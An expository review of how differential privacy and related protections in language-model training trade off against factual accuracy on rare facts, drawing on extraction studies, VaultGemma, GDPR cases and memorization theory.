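# Privacy-Preserving Training and Factual Reliability on Rare Knowledge

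## Why would protecting training data make a model less reliable on rare facts?

Privacy-preserving training is a set of methods for training a machine-learning model so that it depends very little on any single item in its training data. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are interested in it because their models sometimes repeat personal details from web pages in the training data. Much of what people might ask a model about appears on only one or a few web pages. At least in principle, limiting what the model can learn from any single page therefore also makes it less reliable on these rare facts.

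Nothing in the training algorithm distinguishes a rare public fact from a rare private one. For example, a university's department history might be the only web page that names the town where a minor chemist was born, and an old forum might have the only copy of a phone number that a private person once posted. Most people would like a model to be right about the birthplace and to have no trace of the phone number, but both pages reach the algorithm as a name, some ordinary words and a detail that occurs nowhere else. A filter can catch some private details before training, since phone numbers have a recognizable format, but it will do badly with a sentence about where somebody's children go to school.

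### How a model acquires a fact

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next in each passage, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token somewhat more probable next time. The model learns facts through these adjustments rather than from a list that someone enters. If a passage gives a chemist's birthplace as Drammen, the adjustment raises the probability of "Drammen" after those words, and after enough such adjustments the model correctly answers where the chemist was born. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, which completes "My address is 1 Main Street,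 San Francisco CA" with 94107, a correct zip code for the city.

How many adjustments a fact receives depends on how often it appears in the training text. The capital of France appears in a vast number of documents, but most facts appear in very few. This distribution is called long-tailed because, when facts are ranked from most to least frequent, the curve drops steeply and then stays nearly flat for a long way. A *rare fact* appears in anywhere from one to a few dozen training documents, and a *singleton fact*, like the chemist's birthplace, appears exactly once. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), models learn rare facts poorly because the expected adjustment toward a fact is proportional to its frequency, and later updates from more common material often overwrite the few adjustments a rare fact receives.

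A model that has no usable trace of a person's birthplace still assigns probabilities to the next token, so it names a town anyway, usually a plausible one, unless later training has taught it to decline. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, whom a model may describe as a peasant because that is statistically likely. A false statement that a model presents as fact is a *hallucination*, and according to the survey, hallucinations are more common for rarer facts.

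"Memorization" has more than one meaning in this field. *Verbatim memorization* means that a model reproduces a training passage word for word when given its beginning. An exact match doesn't prove memorization, because a capable model can also guess a predictable ending. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of passages from its training data and for about 1.8% of comparable passages from outside it. So roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length was the model guessing predictable text.

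*Label memorization* occurs when a model is right on an example only because that example was in its training data. (In classification tasks, the "label" is the correct answer attached to an example.) If the model correctly answers where the chemist was born when the department history is in the data, but has to guess when it isn't, the model has memorized the label, even if it can't recite a sentence of the history. Label memorization is the only way for a model to be reliably right about a singleton fact that nothing else in the data implies.

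A protection that blocked word-for-word copying but not label memorization would let the model retain a person's birthplace. It would also leave their phone number exposed, because the model could still reveal it in a newly worded sentence.

### Why developers want private training

Carlini and colleagues showed that large language models can leak training data even though they barely overfit, meaning that they do only slightly better on their training data than on new data. For some years, many researchers had associated leaks with overfitting and so assumed that these models posed little danger. Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a large quantity of text and picked out the passages to which it gave suspiciously high probability compared with a reference such as another model. With the help of GPT-2's creators, they checked 1,800 of these against the training data and found that more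 than 600 were verbatim copies. One gave a person's full name, street address, email address, phone number and fax number. The attack worked even on strings that appeared in only one training document.

That person's details were not secret, since they had been online as contact information for a software project. Carlini and colleagues still count the leak as a privacy violation because they hold that information shared for one purpose should not resurface in an unrelated setting. If they are right, whether a rare fact is public or private depends on its context as much as its content, and the text alone often won't settle it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in ChatGPT that had been found in GPT-2. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, they used about $200 worth of queries to recover over 10,000 verbatim training passages,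 including personal details of dozens of people.

Google responded by building privacy protection into a model from the start of training. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the one-billion-parameter model, which a team from Google Research and Google DeepMind pretrained privately on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as an ordinary Gemma 2 model. A common alternative is to pretrain normally and apply privacy only during fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training on specialized data. The team objects that the model may have memorized personal information before fine-tuning begins, and that private fine-tuning erases none of it. The risk is greater when anyone can download the parameters and probe them.

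Developers can now also access text that is much more sensitive than web pages. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) that several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages, which their AI agents could read once a user connected an account. The Commission told the companies that this would break European law and secured their commitments not to do it. The statement makes no exception for privacy-preserving training methods.

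### What the protections promise

*Deduplication* removes exact or near copies of text from the training data, so the model trains on each passage fewer times. *Differential privacy* (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any training outcome.

Private training is a random process, because the algorithm adds noise on purpose, so the same data can yield many different models. Write M for the training procedure, and D and D′ for two datasets that are identical except that one record is present in one of them and missing from the other. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible finished models,

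$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

In words, the probability of any outcome with the record in the data is at most e^ε times its probability without the record, plus δ. The same holds with the two datasets swapped. The factor e^ε is the main allowance, and δ is an additional one that is normally tiny. Together, ε and δ form the *privacy budget*, and smaller values mean a stricter guarantee. If both were 0, no record could have any effect, so the model would learn nothing.

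VaultGemma's budget is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. To apply the guarantee to the two web pages, we can use made-up starting probabilities. Let S be the set of models that complete the phone number correctly, and suppose that training without the forum post produces one by luck once in a million runs. Since e² is about 7.4, training with the post can produce one at most about 7.4 times in a million, so the phone number is safe.

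If a model trained without the department history would name the right birthplace one time in a hundred, a model trained with that page would name it at most about seven times in a hundred. The same inequality that protects the phone number therefore guarantees that the model will fail to give the right town at least 92 times in a hundred.

Both calculations assume that each page sits inside one record. The developer chooses what counts as one protected record, which is called the *privacy unit*. It might be a document, or everything that one user wrote. In *VaultGemma* it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team combined short documents and split long ones to fill these sequences, so a unit can hold several people's pages or only part of one page. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units.

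Under a rule called group privacy, the guarantee of differential privacy weakens when several units of training data carry the same information. At ε = 2 per page, somebody whose phone number appears on six pages has less protection than somebody whose number appears on one. For the same reason, the guarantee does little to stop a private model from learning a fact that thousands of pages repeat.

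Developers usually obtain the guarantee with an algorithm called DP-SGD, which caps each example's influence on the model and adds random noise. It seems to have worked against copying, at least, in Google's VaultGemma. Google gave the model 50-token openings from about a million training samples and found no case where it reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. Every non-private Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some of its training text.

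### Privacy and accuracy in the same law

European law makes it harder to treat a wrong birthplace as a minor harm worth accepting to prevent the leak of a phone number. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires organizations to limit personal data to what their purpose needs and to protect it against unauthorized processing. It also requires the data to be accurate, and organizations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct what is not. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, so it includes a living chemist's birthplace as well as a phone number.

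The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR's application consistent across Europe, gives guidance on the privacy side in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining the personal data of people in its training set, by extraction or by ordinary queries, is insignificant. Developers are not required to pass this test, but they have a considerable incentive to do so because the GDPR does not apply to running a model if doing so involves no personal data. The Board lists differential privacy among the techniques that regulators should look for.

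The Vienna non-profit noyb, which brings data protection cases, has taken the issue of accuracy to regulators. Its *AI hallucinations* (2025) recounts its first complaint on the subject, from April 2024, about a public figure's date of birth that ChatGPT got wrong. The dispute closely resembles the example of the chemist's birthplace. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block the date on certain prompts but could not correct it.

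The second complaint, which noyb (2025) filed with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen who has never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. The crimes were invented, but Holmen does have three sons, and his home town is Trondheim, where ChatGPT said the killings happened. noyb alleges a breach of the accuracy principle. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model until it is accurate about Holmen, and it suggests a fine.

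The answer described in the complaint combined correct details about a private family with a false story about them. The complaint does not concern differential privacy or establish where the correct details came from, and some could be chance. Private training is meant to keep a model from revealing such details, but it does nothing to prevent false stories and might make them more common.

The complaint was still listed as pending on noyb's case page in November 2026, twenty months after filing, and the last log entry dates from June 2025. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads the case, although noyb had argued that Norway was competent to handle it because OpenAI's Dublin office was a sales operation with no real say over ChatGPT. Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, raise the prior legal question of whether an invented statement about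 a real person is personal data at all. Their answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. By that test, the Holmen answer looks like personal data because it includes a real name and a real town. The EDPB leans the same way when it writes of extracting "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred) personal data" from models.

Since the incident, OpenAI has changed ChatGPT so that it searches the web when a user asks about a person. noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT then stopped telling the murder story, but objects that the false data may remain inside the system. This approach is called *retrieval*, which means looking up text in an outside store when a question arrives instead of recalling it from the model's parameters. A simpler remedy would have been *abstention*, or declining to answer. If ChatGPT had replied that it had no information about Holmen,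 it would not have revealed or misstated anything about him.

Researchers have begun to measure whether private training makes models less truthful in practice. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh and Pruthi (2026) find that models pretrained or fine-tuned with DP tend to hallucinate more than non-private counterparts, and that the problem worsens as the privacy budget tightens. A developer deciding whether to use DP also needs to know how much accuracy is lost at a given privacy budget, whether the loss affects only facts that appear once in the training data or also facts that dozens of pages state, and whether retrieval or abstention can make up for it without weakening the privacy protection.

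## How many times must a model see a fact to learn it?

Models trained without privacy protection already fail to learn many rare facts, and protection can't remove facts they would never have learned. The loss due to privacy is the difference between what a model learns with protection and what the same model would have learned without it, so measuring that loss requires an unprotected model as a baseline. Researchers usually count *exposures*, the number of times during training that the model processes text stating the fact. Ten pages that each give the chemist's birthplace make ten exposures, and so does a single page that the model trains on ten times.

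### Counting mentions in real training data

It is hard to count how often a fact appears in a web corpus, because there is no index of the facts and a search for one sentence misses other wordings of the same fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used entity linking, in which software recognizes names in text and matches each to a database entry. Running a linker over 2.1 terabytes of training text took them about three weeks on a 128-core machine. For each trivia question, they then counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born.

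A document that contains both names doesn't always state the fact. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matched documents and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had something relevant. Ten "relevant documents" in their counts may therefore include only three or four that give the answer.

Accuracy still rose with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions from the TriviaQA test that had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. The difficulty of the questions probably doesn't explain this, because people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. More varied data may not help much, because document counts for the same questions correlated strongly across five separately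 collected corpora, so a fact that is rare in one tends to be rare in the others.

To test whether seeing relevant documents makes a model more accurate, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus called C4. They then grouped questions by number of relevant documents, picked 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of the corpus) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both did about equally badly on questions that had few.

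That last result is close to a privacy experiment, because deleting every document that states a fact protects the fact as strictly as possible. It is equivalent to a privacy budget of zero for the whole group of documents. For the rarest facts, deletion barely reduced accuracy, because the model trained on those documents had not learned them either.

### Planting facts on purpose

Researchers who invent their own facts know exactly how often a model has seen them. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, including that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. They wrote 200 to 300 short passages about each fact and mixed them into the web text on which they trained 360-million-parameter models. Accuracy on four-choice questions rose from 34% to 96%. It grew roughly logarithmically with the number of exposures,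 rising steeply over the first 300 and leveling off near 1,000. Gaber and colleagues suspect that studies of natural text report slower learning partly because they count documents that mention the entity without stating the fact, which fits the hand check above.

In their main experiments, they trained one model on both English and Arabic. When the model was asked about a fact in one language, a mention of that fact in the other language counted only about 1% as much as a mention in the language of the question. So a fact repeated on hundreds of Arabic pages can still be rare for someone who asks in English.

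The wording of the mentions matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people, and then asked about the other half. A model that had seen each biography in only one fixed wording could recite it but still fail to say where the person was born. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, report the effect as a rise in accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6% once the training data included paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to where the model stores the detail. Varied wording leads the model to attach it to the person's name, while a single wording leaves it spread over the words of the whole biography, so the name alone isn't enough to retrieve it.

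This finding is a problem for both privacy and factual reliability. A model trained on many identical copies of a passage can reproduce it for anyone who supplies the opening, yet be unable to answer a simple question about its contents.

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store. A person's birth city, for instance, is about 7.6 bits if there are 200 equally likely cities. Their models could store about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact, and about 1 bit with 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. A model of that size is more likely to miss a rare fact because it had too few exposures to it than because it ran out of capacity.

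Those figures come from training data that contained nothing except useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the capacity for useful facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures it fell only by a factor of 1.3. Web text contains a great deal of junk in this sense, so the 100-exposure figure is probably too generous for ordinary pretraining. (A special token at the start of each useful passage, which works much like a website's domain name, cut the twentyfold loss to a twofold one.)

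The size of the corpus has a similar effect. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the text, choosing at random which items would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. On nearly every test, models trained on the larger corpus memorized items less well from the same number of copies. Wei and colleagues recommend this dilution as a way to protect sensitive data, but it will equally weaken a model's memory of the department history, unless the extra text also mentions the chemist.

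Retention also depended on when the texts appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only during the first quarter, the 1-billion-parameter model had not retained them by the end of training. When they inserted them only during the last quarter, the model retained more than one trained on them throughout. Whether a model retains a singleton fact must therefore depend partly on where the fact's one document falls in the training order.

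Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, followed this learning and forgetting in natural text. They annotated English Wikipedia to record which passages mention which people, places and things, including mentions such as "the team" or "his hometown". They then trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on it and tested the largest every 20,000 training steps. These models reached 66% accuracy on questions whose subject and answer often appear together, but only 7.4% overall, because most of the questions concern rare facts.

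The model both learned and forgot facts in every frequency band. Gottesman and colleagues report that it learned 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times in a stretch of training, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. Some of the 8% may be guesswork, since a model can often infer somebody's country or religion from their name. Even if none of it is, the model failed to learn more than 90% of the rarest facts.

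### Why average loss hides rare facts

Developers mostly judge a training run by its validation loss, which is an average over the tokens of held-out text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. If the loss on a token is 0.7 nats higher, the model gave that token about half as much probability.

*What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), a study of numerical precision rather than privacy, shows how much this average can hide. Training with 4-bit numbers should be cheaper than training with the usual 16-bit ones, and published comparisons had found nearly the same loss for both. Lu and Zhang asked whether 4-bit models also learn rare facts as quickly as 16-bit models.

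They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, divided evenly into nine groups. Each biography in the first group appeared once, and the number of appearances doubled with each group, reaching 256 in the ninth. In one set of runs, the models saw only biographies. In the other, biographies of 20,000 people made up 7.2% of a billion tokens, and the rest was educational web text. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence from a biography and checked whether it produced the first token of the missing detail.

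In the web-text runs, the models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from about 10 to 100. The 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many exposures as the 16-bit model to reach the same recall, although its validation loss was only about 2% worse. With biographies alone, it needed 1.32 times as many, and the loss differed by half a percent.

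Lu and Zhang then broke down the loss by how often the model saw each fact. In the biography-only runs, the 4-bit model's loss on the factual details was 0.67 to 0.85 nats higher for facts seen one to four times, but at most 0.07 nats higher for facts seen 32 times or more. The gap averages 0.32 nats when every fact counts equally, but only 0.04 nats when facts are weighted by how often they appear, as they are in the validation loss.

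The arithmetic behind this is simple. For every biography in the stream from the group seen once there are 256 from the group seen most often, and 511 in total. Singletons make up a ninth of all the facts but 0.2% of what the average measures. Facts seen eight times or fewer make up 44% of the facts and about 3% of the average. Lu and Zhang put the general case as a formula. Let q(x) be the share of facts that appear 2ˣ times, let L(x) be the loss on those facts, and suppose that the worse method delays learning by δ doublings. The visible gap in loss is then

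$$\Delta L = \frac{\sum_x q(x)\,2^x\,[L(x-\delta)-L(x)]}{\sum_x q(x)\,2^x} .$$

The factor 2ˣ puts nearly all the weight on frequent facts. Both models have already learned those, so L is almost flat there and a delay barely changes it.

Weighting shrank the gap less in the web-text runs, from 0.53 to 0.32 nats, because the model was still learning even fairly frequent facts. A more basic problem with those runs was that their validation set consisted of web pages without any of the inserted biographies, so it couldn't measure whether the model had learned them.

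Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) also found, in larger models, that loss can fall without a matching gain in knowledge. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, they took three already trained models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained them further on about 9,000 updated Wikipedia pages. Loss on the new text fell steadily while factual recall rose and fell erratically, and the models learned little or nothing about the less common entities. The researchers updated the models through small add-on modules, so the result may not apply to pretraining from scratch.

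### Noise as a cost in exposures

The reason for the delay matters for privacy because private training also adds noise. Rounding to 4 bits puts random errors into the gradient, the adjustment the algorithm computes from each batch of text. Lu and Zhang added noise of the same size and shape, averaging zero, to the gradient in ordinary 16-bit training. The model then needed as many extra exposures as it did with rounding.

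Part of the explanation lies in the optimizer, Adam, which divides each adjustment by a running estimate of its typical size. Suppose that the gradient for some parameter has a mean square of v, and that the noise adds s². The divisor grows from √v to √(v + s²), so each exposure moves the parameter less. If the ratio s²/v is the same for every parameter, a fact needs

$$m = \sqrt{1 + s^2/v}$$

times as many exposures. With noise as strong as the gradient itself, m is about 1.41. In the experiments this cost faded as training went on.

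A second harmful effect persisted, in which noise takes up part of each update that would otherwise carry information. In a test with twice the 4-bit error, this effect accounted for about two thirds of the total harm. A higher learning rate did not make up for it, since a larger step enlarges both the signal and the noise.

The noise in DP-SGD also averages to zero, so it should delay the learning of rare facts too. But the multipliers of 1.3 to 1.5 don't transfer to DP-SGD, which also caps each example's influence and needs enough noise to hide any single record. Lu and Zhang's models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters, and were trained on at most a billion tokens. The test prompts repeated a wording from training.

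One of their attempted remedies, a version of the chip maker Nvidia's published 4-bit recipe, closed 60% of the gap in loss but only 42% of the gap in exposures, measured on a logarithmic scale. A private model might similarly come close to its non-private counterpart on loss but still be well behind on rare facts, so an evaluation that measured only loss could miss the problem.

### Where the cost of privacy should fall

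In web text, recall starts near zero, climbs steeply as the number of exposures grows, and then levels off. Noise shifts this curve to the right, so the same recall takes more exposures. The loss of recall is small for the rarest facts, which models fail to recall with or without noise, and for the most common facts, which they recall either way. It is largest in between, where the curve is steep. At the end of Lu and Zhang's web-text runs, the largest deficit was 17 percentage points of recall, for facts seen 32 times.

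Models of up to a few billion parameters fail to learn most facts that appear only once in their training data, with or without privacy. Private training should therefore mainly affect facts with several to some hundreds of mentions. The upper limit depends on how far DP-SGD shifts the curve relating mentions to recall, which only tests on privately trained models can settle. For example, privacy does little further harm to a small model's recall of a chemist's birthplace if it appears on one page, but could do more for a somewhat better-known chemist with forty pages.

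This suggests that the facts removed by privacy protection are not mainly private. A small model usually fails to learn a phone number that somebody posted once in a forum, even without privacy protection. Facts with forty mentions are more often public, although copied web pages and data brokers can spread a private detail just as widely.

### Do larger models need fewer exposures?

The argument about singletons weakens if larger models can learn from a single mention, and some evidence suggests they can. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies to memorize a text than the 1-billion-parameter model did. With the 100-billion-token corpus, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions. But the inserted text was the test question itself with its answer, which is much easier to reuse than a passing mention in a department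 history. After 16 copies of the inserted biographies, an attacker who knew the rest of the text could extract nearly every missing detail from the 8-billion-parameter model, while an attacker who knew only the name did far worse. Carlini and colleagues also extracted strings from GPT-2 that came from a single document, so even an old model learned some singletons.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, estimated the effect of size on natural text. They trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on the same Wikipedia articles, counted the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, and had each model rank a list of possible answers. They modelled the probability of a correct answer after x such sentences as

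$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}} ,$$

where a higher α means faster learning. For models of the Llama design, α was 0.103 at 208 million parameters and 0.120 at 360 million. By this formula the larger model would need about 52 mentions to do as well as the smaller one does with 100. One mention would take it from 12% to 19%, so most singletons would still be out of reach. The fit is rough, since it predicts 62% at 1,000 mentions while both models got more than 85% of the facts above 1,024.

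Gottesman and colleagues, by contrast, found that going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but had little effect on rarer ones. The disagreement may come from the tests. Gottesman and colleagues had the model produce the answer, whereas Christoph and colleagues only checked which of several answers the model assigned the highest probability, and even a weakly learned fact can change that ranking.

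There is less evidence about much larger models. Kandpal and colleagues found that the BLOOM models' accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose steadily with each multiplication of model size. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. This suggests that size alone was a poor remedy, but it isn't a forecast, because it extrapolates far from one family of models and training methods have since changed. Kandpal and colleagues found retrieval more promising.

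Larger models may also get more out of varied mentions. Lee and colleagues trained models on recent papers, court opinions and medical cases, and replaced some of the repetitions with blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages on the same material. This made little difference at 1 billion parameters, helped at 7 billion and helped more at 32 billion. Variety helps with facts that several documents discuss in different ways, which are the facts that privacy-preserving training already puts at risk, but not with facts mentioned only once.

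Larger models probably need fewer exposures to learn a fact, so the largest would learn some singletons, and private training can prevent that. Larger corpora have the opposite effect, making singletons harder to learn. None of these experiments planted singletons in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens, so it is unclear which effect is stronger at that scale. VaultGemma is a small model, and its training set is 26 times as large as the larger corpus of Wei and colleagues, so it would probably have missed most singletons even without private training.

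## Does accuracy on rare cases require memorization?

The experiments above measured how often models memorize rare facts. They did not test whether a model could be accurate on rare cases without memorizing them. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proves that when data has a long tail, any learner that comes close to the best achievable accuracy must memorize the labels of many examples it has seen only once, including some that are useless. This contradicts the long-standing teaching in machine-learning courses that memorization is a fault because a model that fits every oddity in its training data tends to do worse on new data. If that were true of rare cases, private training would reduce accuracy very little.

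Feldman set out to explain why classifiers memorize examples that seem useless for learning. Image and text classifiers typically get 95–100% of their training examples right, but often only 50–80% of new ones. With a gap that large, they must have memorized many labels, including those of highly atypical or mislabeled examples.

### Useful examples that look like useless ones

Feldman treats each class of data as a mixture of many *subpopulations*. Photographs of birds, for example, vary by species and by whether the bird is shown close up, in foliage, or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common, and a long tail of them are rare. A learner can't reliably classify examples from a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example from it.

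A training set of n examples from such a mixture will contain many subpopulations exactly once. Some of these singletons come from subpopulations that make up about 1/n of all data. Another example from the same subpopulation will probably appear among the next n, so memorizing the label is worthwhile. Other singletons are useless outliers, from subpopulations so rare that another example is unlikely ever to appear. A learner cannot distinguish the two kinds, because each appears only once in the training set, so it has to memorize every singleton to be sure of keeping the useful ones.

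Feldman defines how far a training algorithm A memorizes the i-th example of a dataset S as

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i] .$$

Here xᵢ is the example, yᵢ is its label, h is the trained model, and S with the superscript \i is the dataset without that example. The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Suppose 90 of every 100 models trained with the department history name the chemist's birthplace correctly, and only 1 of every 100 trained without it does. Then mem is 0.89, above the threshold of 0.5 that Feldman suggests for calling a label memorized.

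The definition also implies that the chance of an error on xᵢ equals the chance of an error when the example is left out of the data, minus mem. If the rest of the data doesn't reveal the answer, an algorithm with low mem will get it wrong. This applies to differential privacy, among other techniques, because it limits mem.

### The price of each unlearned example

In the simplest version of the model there are N separate points, each with a label and a frequency, and no point resembles any other. The learner may know how the frequencies are spread in general, but not which point has which frequency. Feldman proves that

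$$\mathrm{err}(A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}] ,$$

where err(A) is the algorithm's expected error on new data and opt is the lowest error that any algorithm could reach from the same number of examples. The price per singleton is

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\!\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\!\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]} ,$$

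where α is the frequency of a point, as a share of all data, and the averages run over the frequencies that a point might have. The term α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a point of frequency α appears exactly once among n examples. So τ₁ is the expected frequency of a point, given that it has appeared once. A learner that gets the point wrong will err every time it comes up again, and τ₁ is how often that should be.

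Feldman calculates this for the Zipf distribution, a long-tailed distribution in which the i-th most common point has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With N = n = 50,000, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. The rarest point has a frequency of about 0.09/n, so memorizing a typical singleton reduces error about five times as much as memorizing the rarest one. About 17% of the training examples are singletons. A learner that memorizes none of them and guesses among ten equally likely labels gets nine tenths of them wrong, so its excess error is about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, on top of an unavoidable 15%. With two labels, it gets half of them wrong, and the excess is about 4 points.

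The result depends on the shape of the tail. If the data contains only common points and vanishingly rare ones, with nothing near a frequency of 1/n, almost every singleton is useless, and Feldman shows that ignoring them all barely increases error.

Feldman also extends the theorem to data with some wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the best strategy is still to memorize it. So if the only page about a person gave the wrong birthplace, a near-optimal learner would memorize that too.

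### Testing the theory on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data. Computing mem directly would have required retraining without each image in turn, which means millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. By comparing the models trained on a given image with the rest, they estimated how much that image raised accuracy on itself (its memorization) and on each test image (its influence).

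About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization estimate of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. So the memorized images contributed more to accuracy than random images did, but not by much.

The evidence from individual pairs of images is stronger. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test images, and for 774 of them only one training image had an effect this large. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. As the theory predicts, memorizing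 one of these training images helped with one or two similar test images and hardly anything else. However, in the pairs with an influence above 40 points, fewer than a fifth of the total, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or from the same set of photos.

The finding also extends to image models that learn general features without labels. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) reports that removing the most memorized images from the training data harmed performance on later tasks, including estimating depth in a scene, more than removing random images did.

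On the other hand, *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) found that typical images can matter more than memorized ones. It ranked ImageNet images by an approximate measure of each image's influence on its own prediction. Removing the lowest-ranked images, which a model can predict from the others, hurt accuracy more than removing the highest-ranked. This is hard to reconcile with Feldman and Zhang's suggestion that most random images are easy and therefore dispensable, although the two studies used different measures. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which implies only that skipping rare examples reduces accuracy, not that they matter more than common ones.

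### Storing details that don't matter

Label memorization is less harmless when a model can't keep the birthplace without also keeping much of the rest of the page. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks where this happens. In one of them, the data falls into clusters, and the learner has to recognize new members of each. Each cluster fixes a few of d yes-or-no features and leaves the others random. A learner with a single example from a cluster can't tell which features are fixed, so it has to keep nearly all of them, including the random ones.

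Brown and colleagues prove that any learner with near-optimal accuracy on such tasks must store information proportional in size to the entire training set. Someone who already knew the clusters could write a far smaller model that is just as accurate. The extra information the learner stores consists of incidental details of particular examples.

Their other main task imitates language modeling. Each source has its own hidden string of d random bits. A training example shows the beginning of the string, up to a random length, and the test shows another beginning and asks for the next bit. As the test may stop anywhere, any bit might be needed. In the simplest case, with one noiseless example, a model whose error is within a small ε of the best possible must carry at least

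$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\bigl(1-h(2\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

bits of information about it. (This ε measures error and has nothing to do with the privacy budget.) The fraction (d+1)/2 is the average length of an example, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For a model within one percentage point of the optimum, the formula gives about 86% of the example.

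Brown and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could extract the information, since a proof that the model contains it doesn't show this. They trained ordinary classifiers on artificial clusters, attacked them using only queries, and recovered an average of more than 97% of the bits of the singletons. They point out that the details a successful learner has to keep are also the most likely to be sensitive, because they come from unique members of small groups.

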